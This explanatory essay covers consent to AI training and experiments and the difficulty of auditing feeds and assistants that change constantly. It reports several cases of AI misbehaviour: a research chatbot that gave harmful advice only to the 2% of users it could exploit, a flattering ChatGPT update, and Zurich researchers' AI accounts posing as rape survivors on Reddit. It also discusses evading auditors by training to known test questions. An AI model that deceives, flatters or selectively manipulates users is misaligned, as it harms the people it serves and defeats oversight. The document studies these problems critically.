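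Regulators and courts have accepted this ground in some cases, though its use for AI training remains contested. In May 2025 an appeal court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training on adults' public posts. The ruling was preliminary, and public posts are less private than chats.

On 21 October 2026 the EU's member states agreed on a position that would add an article to the GDPR allowing companies to develop and run AI systems on the basis of legitimate interest. The article isn't law yet. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, reports that the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027 and must then negotiate with the member states. The privacy group noyb (2026) calls the plan "digital expropriation". In a survey of 114 senior compliance professionals in Irish financial services, 64% opposed letting organisations use personal data for AI without consent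 (Kitson, 2026, *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy*).

A company that relies on legitimate interest at least doesn't claim that users agreed to the training. It has to show that the training is fair to them, and can't answer every complaint by pointing to a ticked consent box. But the company makes that judgement first, and users who disagree have to find the form for objecting.

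### When other people say yes

Barocas and Nissenbaum's main argument is that one person's refusal to share data achieves little when others agree to share theirs, a problem they call the "tyranny of the minority". Their example is the American retailer Target, which wanted to know which customers were pregnant. A few had told it by joining its baby shower registry. Analysts worked out what was distinctive about those women's shopping, then looked for the same purchases in everyone else's records. Target could then infer that a customer was pregnant even if she had tried to keep it from the company.

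Suppose 10,000 people let a video app learn from their viewing, and 30% of them stay longer when it shows frightening health videos after midnight. If they resemble the app's other users, the company can be fairly confident that between 29% and 31% of all users would do the same. The app can then show these videos to someone who has refused to let it learn from her, because it only needs to know the time.

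Training a model on users' approval affects people who don't take part in the training. Someone who had opted out of training and never rated a reply got the same flattering ChatGPT in April 2025 as everyone else. Refusing can also make the product worse for those who refuse, if their needs differ from those of the people who agree.

Refusing consent still keeps a person's own words out of the training data, which matters because models sometimes memorise personal details and repeat them. It protects people much less from what the system learns.

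### Taking it back

Users can usually withdraw permission for future use of their data. Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* says that after someone turns off training, the company will leave their stored chats out of later training runs, but the data stays in models it has already trained and in training already started.

The company can delete a stored chat, but King and colleagues say that it is practically impossible to isolate the effect of any one piece of training data on a model. Retraining the model without the chat would remove its effect, but this would be far too expensive to do for one person's chat. The US Federal Trade Commission has made three companies delete both the personal data they had used and the algorithms they had built from it, though none was a large chatbot developer.

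Consent to training can be valid even if the training can't be undone. People consent to irreversible surgery, and someone who gives an interview can't make readers forget it. But the company has to tell users beforehand that the decision is permanent, and a switch they can flip at any time suggests that they can reverse it.

Withdrawing from a system's influence is even harder. People who leave X's ranked feed still follow the accounts it led them to follow, and no setting can undo any changes the feed made to their opinions.

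### Facebook's experiment on emotions

For one week in January 2012, Facebook ran an experiment on the feeds of 689,003 people without telling them. It hid some of their friends' positive posts from one group and some of the negative ones from another, while two comparison groups had posts hidden at random. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published the results in 2014 as *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts.

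"Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks" said that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data use policy when they created their accounts. *Forbes* then reported that the policy in force during the experiment, in January 2012, hadn't mentioned research, and that Facebook added the word four months later. Even with the word, users would have agreed at most to let Facebook study their data, not to let it try to alter their mood. They also couldn't drop out of an experiment they didn't know about. The journal later published a statement of concern about informed consent and the lack of a way to opt out.

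Kramer, who worked at Facebook, said the company wanted to know whether friends' happy posts made people feel left out and whether gloomy ones made them avoid Facebook. Users might well want the first question answered. Facebook's ranking system was also already hiding some posts from every user. If Facebook had hidden the same cheerful posts because an algorithm predicted they would get fewer clicks, few people would have heard about it.

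### AI accounts on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The accounts left more than 1,700 comments. In some, the AI claimed to be a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some replies, the researchers first used another model to guess the original poster's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history. The researchers falsely told the AI that the participants had given informed consent.

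The forum's members had clearly consented to persuasion, since they had asked for it. But they had agreed to hear from people who meant what they said, and the forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments, so their consent did not cover the ones the researchers posted.

A university ethics committee had reviewed the project and warned that it would be exceptionally challenging. The committee advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. The moderators learned of the experiment only after the researchers had finished collecting data, and told the members in April 2025. The university formally warned the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish.

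The researchers argued that they could not have run the study if people had known about it. That is true of the exact study they ran, but they could have recruited volunteers and warned them that some replies over the coming months might come from an AI, without saying which. Velez and colleagues also hid their chatbot's aim, but their participants had signed up for a study.

### Do people object to harm or to testing?

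Companies run A/B tests constantly, and asking for consent to each one would be tiresome. Defenders of the practice can cite *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019), which reports 16 studies with 5,873 people. In one scenario, a hospital director wants to prevent infections by reminding doctors of safety steps. The director could print the steps on every doctor's badge, hang them on a poster in every room, or assign patients at random to one or the other and see which group does better. People often thought it was fine to impose either policy on everyone untested, but inappropriate to compare the two.

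This is hard to justify. A director who picks posters on a hunch also exposes every patient to an untested policy, and never finds out whether badges would have saved more of them. A company that redesigns its app for everyone at once does the same to its users.

It isn't clear how often people object to experimentation itself. Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2020), in *Critical Condition*, found that people disliked a company's experiment no more than they disliked the worst version in it. If that is right, people who object to a test are mostly objecting to one of the versions being tested.

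The defence covers only tests in which each version would be acceptable if the company adopted it, such as a test of two layouts for a settings menu. It doesn't cover the Zurich study, because nobody would accept a policy of filling the forum with invented rape survivors. Facebook's experiment, which hid friends' good news to see whether people became gloomier, falls between these cases. Hiding good news would be an odd policy to adopt outside a test, though a feed might have that effect unintentionally.

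The director also wants what the patients want, fewer infections. A company that tests which of two chatbots brings people back more often may be looking for the better one or the one people use more compulsively.

Meyer and colleagues found that some people object to a test but accept an untested launch. That is inconsistent, but they could fix it by objecting to the launch as well. When OpenAI released its flattering update, testing it on a small group was much less of a problem than giving the winning version to everybody.

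### Alternatives to a tick at sign-up

King and colleagues want the law to make developers ask people before training on their chats. The campaign group EFF makes a weaker demand in *How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (2026), that people should always be able to opt out. The difference is large in practice because most people never change a default. OpenAI labels its training switch "Improve the model for everyone", which King and colleagues think is meant to make people feel guilty for turning it off.

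Companies reply that they need the data, but Barocas and Nissenbaum argue that a modest group of willing people can reveal nearly as much as everyone would. If so, a company with 100 million users could learn a great deal from the 10 million who might say yes. The volunteers would differ from other users, so the company would have to correct for that or recruit more widely. Asking users before training on their data seems a reasonable rule, though it would not address how the finished model influences people.

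Renewed consent would suit a changing system better, but someone has to decide which changes are large enough to require it. OpenAI misjudged its April 2025 update, which it expected to be subtle. Cursor can release a new version every five hours, and people who had to approve each one would soon stop reading, as they have with cookie banners. Asking again when a company starts using a new signal or pursuing a new goal would make more sense, since those change the process that users agreed to. The system may also have influenced users by the time they are asked again. After a month with a friendly chatbot, people wanted AI companionship more, and they might agree to things they would have refused at the start.

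A *duty of loyalty* would apply regardless of what users had agreed to. The legal scholar Jack Balkin has argued that companies which hold people's data should owe them duties like those of doctors and lawyers, who may not use what they learn against their patients or clients. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog have proposed a duty of loyalty for privacy law. Such a duty is well suited to influence, because nobody can agree in advance to influence that nobody foresees. Lina Khan and David Pozen object that a company that depends on advertising can't be loyal to both its users and its shareholders. A court would also have to decide what loyalty requires when Alice asks for vegetables in March and a burger in April. It could still decide easy cases, such as a chatbot that lies to stop people from leaving.

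For experiments, Barocas and Nissenbaum point to medicine, where independent experts decide that a study is worth its risks before any patient sees a consent form, so the patient's signature isn't the only protection. US rules on human-subjects research mostly bind institutions that receive federal money, and companies' own product tests generally fall outside them. Reviewing every A/B test would be pointless, but reviewers could concentrate on tests that deceive people, try to change their moods or beliefs, or single out the vulnerable. The Zurich case shows that reviewers would also need the power to reject a test.

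The last option is for users to decide together. If other people's choices determine what a system learns, a representative panel of users could negotiate what it trains on and which experiments it permits. The students who would have paid for everyone to leave TikTok wanted an outcome that none of them could bring about alone. But a panel chosen from hundreds of millions of strangers would struggle to represent them, and a majority that likes a chatty companion could impose it on people who find it harmful. Collective consent looks more practical in smaller groups. The moderators of r/changemyview, for example, could have consented or refused on behalf of their forum if the researchers had asked them first.

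### What do users understand?

The choice between these alternatives depends partly on how much users can understand when a company explains itself well. Older evidence about feeds is discouraging. For *"I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]"* (2015), Eslami and colleagues interviewed 40 Facebook users and found that 25 didn't know an algorithm was choosing what they saw. Some had thought friends were hiding posts from them. More people probably know about ranking now, but knowing that an algorithm picks videos is very different from knowing how a thumbs-up affects a future model.

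A chatbot company could test this by randomly assigning new users to three groups. One group would get accounts with training on, and another would get accounts with training off. The third would read a one-minute explanation and then have to choose, with neither option preselected. A month later, researchers would ask everyone the same factual questions, such as whether turning off memory stops training and whether the company can remove a chat from a finished model.

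Suppose 90% of the first group leave training on. If 80% of the third group also choose it and can answer the questions, the default roughly matches what informed users want, and requiring companies to ask first would change little. If only 30% of the third group choose it, most of the first group's agreement came from the default, and the case for opt-in is strong.

The third group might also fail the questions, even after a good explanation. Clearer forms and more frequent requests would then help little, and users would have to be protected by reviewers and by duties that users can't waive. People may well do better on some questions than on others. Most could probably learn that a company keeps their chats, which would make consent a sensible rule for data collection. They would probably be less able to predict how a year with the assistant would change them.

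## Can a system that keeps changing be audited?

If users can't foresee what a system will do to them, they depend on someone else to check it. But an auditor who tests a feed or an assistant learns only how one version treated a few accounts in a particular week, and the company may replace that version before the auditor finishes the report. A kettle is easier to audit because one test applies to every kettle of that model for years.

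### Why an audit result expires

The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. Suppose an audit takes five months, or 150 days, and the company releases a new version every five hours, the fastest pace that Jackson and colleagues report for Cursor's coding assistant. The number of versions is then:

150 × 24 ÷ 5 = 720

Most versions will differ only slightly from the one before, so a problem in the first may well remain in the last, but auditors can't assume that it does. If they spread their tests over the five months, their average results may not describe any version that people used.

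Users of the same version can also get different treatment. Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot that gave harmful advice to the 2% of users it could exploit and sound advice to everyone else. If an auditor picks 30 users at random, the chance that none of them belongs to a group that small is:

0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55

The auditor would miss the problem more than half the time, and would need 149 users for a 95% chance of including at least one from the group. Many audits have worse odds, because auditors invent their test users and won't invent a gullible one unless they suspect that gullibility matters.

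What people post changes too, so the same algorithm may recommend very different videos during an election. Some effects also take time to appear. Kirk and colleagues' friendly chatbots increased people's interest in AI companionship over a month, but an auditor who chatted with one for an hour might have found it pleasant and missed this effect.

### Repeating the TikTok audits

A *sock-puppet audit* tests a platform from outside, using automated accounts that imitate users. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) tried to repeat two such audits and found that they quickly become outdated.

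The researchers ran TikTok accounts in pairs. Each account scrolled through 250 videos in each of four sessions, held about a day apart. In most tests, one account in the pair also did something the other didn't, such as liking videos about pets or watching them for longer. Differences between the two feeds should then show what TikTok responds to.

The work took about nine person-months over five months. The published code for one of the original audits lacked essential parts, and the link to the other's code didn't work. TikTok changed the structure of its web pages several times during the work. It banned five of the researchers' accounts towards the end of the audit and 15 more afterwards. In Italy it banned accounts so quickly that the researchers couldn't run the audit.

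When they compared their results with the earlier ones, from more than three years before in one case, much had changed:

| | Earlier audits | 2025 repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity between the feeds of two accounts that behave identically | 35% | 10% |
| Action with the strongest effect on the feed | Following a creator | Watching a video |
| Effect of watching for longer | Little increase beyond 75% of the video | Much stronger at four times the video's length |
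| Share of videos matching the account's interests | 30–50% | About 36% |

Only the last result held up. Following may have seemed to matter less because TikTok's recommender never received the accounts' likes and follows, rather than because TikTok has come to rely more on viewing time. Mosnar and colleagues asked TikTok for its records of their accounts, as European privacy law allows. The records listed the videos watched, but for most accounts they didn't list the likes and follows. The same was true of ordinary accounts used only through the website.

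There were other possible explanations. In earlier work, some accounts had watched a smaller share of each video they were supposed to like than of the other videos. The results also depended on how similarity was measured. Under a strict comparison of hashtags, accounts in different countries saw almost entirely different videos, but under a looser one the videos were around 65% similar.

The repeat audit therefore can't establish whether TikTok's algorithm changed, its videos changed or the tests differed. The original researchers could have made this easier to work out by publishing the videos their accounts saw. Mosnar and colleagues recommend that auditors release their code and data, repeat their audits over long periods and on several platforms, and use accounts that behave more like people. They also want platforms to stop banning accounts used for legitimate research. A regulator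 can use a test to check whether a company has fixed the problem only if the test can be rerun.

### A feed that changed during the experiment

Working with the company doesn't remove the difficulty. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, Guess and colleagues compared Facebook's usual ranked feed with a chronological one. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the ranked feed during that time, which the original paper didn't report. Meta wanted to limit false claims of voter fraud after the election. As a result, the study's baseline feed was different at the end of the experiment.

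Bagchi and colleagues used data on news views that Meta had shared with researchers. They found that the share of views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% after election day and stayed lower until early March. Guess and colleagues had reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Suppose Meta's changes caused the whole 24% fall and applied throughout the experiment. Without them, the ranked feed's share of untrustworthy content, relative to the chronological feed's, would have been:

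(1 − 0.409) ÷ (1 − 0.24) ≈ 0.78

The ranked feed would still have looked better, but by 22% instead of 41%. This estimate is rough because the changes covered only part of the experiment and the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently. A surge of false stories around the election could also have hidden some of the changes' effect.

Guess and colleagues had cautioned in their paper that the results might have differed with another ranking system. That is a reasonable defence of their estimate, which describes the feed Facebook was running that autumn. It is a weaker defence of the conclusion readers might draw, that Facebook's ordinary feed reduces misinformation, because they could not tell from the paper how unusual the feed was.

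The researchers had negotiated a good deal of independence from Meta, which could reject their study designs only for legal, privacy or feasibility reasons and couldn't censor the findings (Princeton SPIA, 2023). They had also registered their plans in advance, but platforms don't do the same for changes to their algorithms. In 2024, the exact timing and effects of most of the 63 changes were still not public. Bagchi and colleagues warn that a company could improve its feed while it knows researchers are watching. The election is enough to explain what Meta did in 2020, but a dated log of major changes would let researchers check for themselves.

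### What each method can detect

No single method covers all the ways a learning system can go wrong:

| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sock puppets | How a feed responds when one thing about an account changes | Rare kinds of user, and effects on what people want or believe |
| Donated user data | What real people saw over months or years | Why they saw it, and what happens to people who don't donate |
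| Platform data under the DSA | Patterns across millions of users, including small groups | Anything the company doesn't record |
| Internal A/B records | What a change did to real users' behaviour | Outcomes the company didn't measure |
| Fixed tests rerun on every version | When a known problem appears or gets worse | Problems nobody thought to test for |
| Preserved old versions | Whether the system changed or its surroundings did | Faults that every version shares |

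Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026), in *The DSA's Blind Spot*, used sock puppet accounts to check whether TikTok complied with the Digital Services Act's ban on showing minors adverts based on profiling. They created three pairs, each with one minor and one adult who had the same interests, collected 7,095 videos over ten days, and used an AI model to label the adverts. TikTok showed the minors few formal adverts, and these didn't appear to depend on their interests. But the minors also saw paid partnerships and brands' own promotions, which the ban doesn't cover because nobody pays TikTok to show them. These closely matched the minors' interests, and the match was five to eight times stronger than for the formal adverts shown to adults.

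Running the accounts in pairs reduces the problem of TikTok changing during the audit, because both accounts in a pair use it over the same ten days. An update could still affect them differently, but it is unlikely to explain a consistent gap between them. The audit can't show whether the gap will still be there next spring, and three pairs are too few to detect treatment that affects only a small share of teenagers.

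Another way to find unusual cases is to let users do the testing. *Why am I seeing this* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that creates imaginary people who differ mainly in one respect, such as age, and collects the adverts that websites show them. Someone who suspects that she sees jewellery adverts because she is a woman can use it to check. Chen and colleagues argue that conventional audits are often out of date when they appear and concentrate on the most popular sites and the most common suspicions. However, their tool tests only what users already suspect, and they tried it with only 15 participants.

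Researchers could study small groups better with a platform's own data than with test accounts. On a platform with 100 million users, 2% is two million people, and their records would reveal a pattern that 30 test accounts might miss. Under Article 40 of the DSA, vetted researchers can ask a national regulator to require a very large platform to share internal data for research on systemic risks. Article 40(12) covers data already public, and Mosnar and colleagues read it as also allowing researchers to run automated accounts even if a platform's terms forbid them. Voluntary access is less dependable. By 2024, Meta had gone two years without updating the data that Bagchi and colleagues used.

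Published code is also useful, as when Mick noticed that X had raised its "not interested" penalty. But the code doesn't show what the model has learned from users, so the feed can drift while the code stays the same.

Comparing a model with its saved earlier versions is the best way to separate drift in the model from changes in what people post. Suppose alarming health videos make up 2% of a test account's feed in January and 6% in June. The company could run January's model on June's videos, using the same viewing history. If the old model also chose 6%, the feed probably changed because more such videos were available. If it chose 2%, the model must have changed. Outsiders would need the company's help to run this test, and nobody could run it if the company had deleted the January model.

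### Rules for products that keep learning

European and American regulators have both had to decide when a product that learns becomes a new product. Under the EU's AI Act, the maker of a high-risk system, such as software that ranks job applicants, must assess the system again after substantially modifying it. *Article 43* makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after release, if the maker determined the changes in advance and documented them. *Recital 128* adds that the original assessment must have covered those changes.

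The European Commission's *Article 15* requires makers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate feedback loops or reduce them as far as possible, and to deal with any that remain. For example, a recruitment tool might learn from which applicants succeed in interviews, but also decide who gets one. If it wrongly rejects people from small towns, it will never receive the data that could correct it.

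These rules don't apply yet, because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) delayed them. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the law doesn't say how detailed a plan for future changes must be, so a company could try to write a plan that covers almost any change. For most of the listed uses, the maker also does the assessment itself, so nobody outside the company has to approve the plan before release.

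Auditing is also harder when systems depend on each other. The think tank CERRE, whose work on this had support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, describes a hypothetical hospital in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). One AI system rates patients' risk before surgery, and another uses the rating to decide when to alert nurses afterwards. A planned update improves the first system but slightly changes what its ratings mean, so the second system may get worse although nobody has changed it. The parts of an assistant, such as its model and its memory, could affect each other in the same way.

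The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts *predetermined change control plans* for medical AI. According to its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan describes the intended changes, how the maker will develop and test them, and their likely effects. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the maker can then make the listed changes without applying again. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that a plan is not blanket permission for a device to learn by itself or for its maker to replace the model freely.

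Fibresolve, a system for diagnosing a lung disease, has been through such an update. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the new version had to meet the same accuracy targets as the original, on patients whose data were not used to train it. The developers also checked that it did no worse than the previous version for particular groups of patients.

Medical AI changes much less often than a feed. *AEGIS* says that manufacturers generally lock these devices once they are on the market, and that each later change needs controlled testing. It also says that the FDA's database of adverse events doesn't capture a gradual decline in accuracy, because no single step counts as an event. Similarly, a feed that reduced people's sleep by a few more minutes each month wouldn't produce an incident to report.

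### A change plan for a feed

The AI Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include ordinary feeds or general assistants. CERRE points out that a general-purpose assistant usually has no initial assessment to compare later versions against. Regulators who wanted change plans for these systems would first have to create that baseline.

A video app's plan might let it retrain every hour on viewing times, "not interested" presses and survey answers. The plan could also limit how many alarming health videos the app shows after midnight, overall and to the most affected 1% of users. If a version exceeded either limit, the app would return to the last version that stayed within both. Using a new signal or goal would require a new review.

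The plan would have to compare each version with a fixed baseline as well as with the version before. Suppose it allowed a new version to score up to 0.1% lower than its predecessor on a safety test, a drop too small for most tests to notice. After 720 versions, the score could have fallen to this fraction of the original:

0.999⁷²⁰ ≈ 0.49

The score would have halved even though every update would have passed. Fibresolve's developers avoided this by requiring the new version to meet the original targets.

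A more important difference between feeds and lung tests is that people disagree about what a good feed would do. A patient either has the disease or doesn't, so the FDA and the manufacturer can agree on what accuracy means. A regulator that set a feed a target for user satisfaction or political balance would be taking sides. It is easier to agree on limits for recognised harms, which for an assistant could include encouraging drug use or lying to people who want to end a conversation.

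The EU already has some of the powers it would need to audit systems that keep changing. With certain exceptions, the Digital Omnibus makes the Commission's AI Office the sole enforcer of the AI Act for AI in very large platforms and for assistants whose makers also built the underlying model. The office can demand access to these systems, make companies keep data and documents, and appoint outside auditors. It could plausibly use these powers to have old versions preserved. But it can use them only to enforce the AI Act, which imposes few requirements on an ordinary feed beyond its bans.

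### Privacy, gaming and cost

Companies can object that auditors would see private information. The objection is serious for assistants, because a chat about a divorce also contains details about the spouse, who never agreed to share them. Preserved models are also a problem because they may contain traces of data that users have asked the company to delete.

Much auditing doesn't need personal data, though. Sock puppets are fake accounts, so they hold no real person's data, and Bagchi and colleagues detected the change in Facebook's feed from counts of how often people viewed each news story. When auditors do need real conversations, they could work on the company's own computers and take away only totals. A company could also delete old models after a year or two, which would reduce the remaining risk but not remove it.

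If a platform explains its ranking in detail, spammers can use the explanation to game it, and a platform that tolerates automated accounts for research may also let in propagandists' accounts. Article 40 partly addresses this concern by letting a platform ask for changes when a data request would expose trade secrets or weaken its security. A platform could also register approved researchers' accounts and exempt them from bans.

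But a company that knows which accounts belong to auditors can treat them better than everyone else. A regulator could keep the list and give it only to the company staff who handle bans, while auditors run some unregistered accounts as a check. Tests for assistants need similar protection. If developers know the questions, training can improve the answers to those questions and nothing else, so auditors should keep some questions secret and replace them regularly.

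The cost objection is strongest against audits like the TikTok one, which took nine person-months for one study of one platform. Few universities could afford such an audit every month. CERRE also warns that developers could face significant compliance costs if regulators treated every test on real users as a product launch, though it accepts that too loose a rule would undermine the AI Act.

Large companies already do much of the necessary work. Cursor runs automated tests on each version before releasing it, so the extra expense would be in letting outsiders add tests and see the results. A company could keep one version a week, or about 21 over five months, instead of all 720. At three terabytes each, those would take up about 63 terabytes, which is very little for a company with millions of users. Small companies could reasonably have lighter duties, as they do under the DSA.

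### Auditing the auditors

Continuous auditing means running the same checks on successive versions of a system, with people investigating anything unusual. A large platform could plant changes for auditors to find, which would help show whether this works better than a yearly audit.

Over five months, the company would secretly introduce 40 harmless changes at random times. It might show 2% of users more cookery videos, or have an assistant ask more follow-up questions when someone mentions a pet. Each change would have to be acceptable even outside the experiment. One team would audit continuously and another would do a conventional audit with the same budget. Researchers would then compare how many changes each team found, how quickly it found them and how often it raised a false alarm.

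False alarms could determine whether auditing works. If a check wrongly flags one harmless version in 100, it will raise about seven false alarms over 720 versions. Fifty such checks would raise about 360, an average of one for every two versions, and engineers would soon stop investigating them. Auditors could set a higher threshold, but would then miss more small changes, including some that affect only 2% of users.

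Testing auditors on old failures, such as the versions of ChatGPT from spring 2025, would be less informative because everyone now knows to look for flattery in them. The planted changes would be new to the auditors, but would still be easier to find than some real harms because they would appear suddenly and in what the system shows or says. To detect a gradual change in what users want, the platform would also need to follow people for a year or more.

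Finding problems is useful only if the company then fixes them, so the researchers should also track the real faults auditors discover and rerun the relevant tests for several months after each repair. If a fault keeps returning after a few dozen updates, the training signal is probably recreating it, and the company will have to change the signal.
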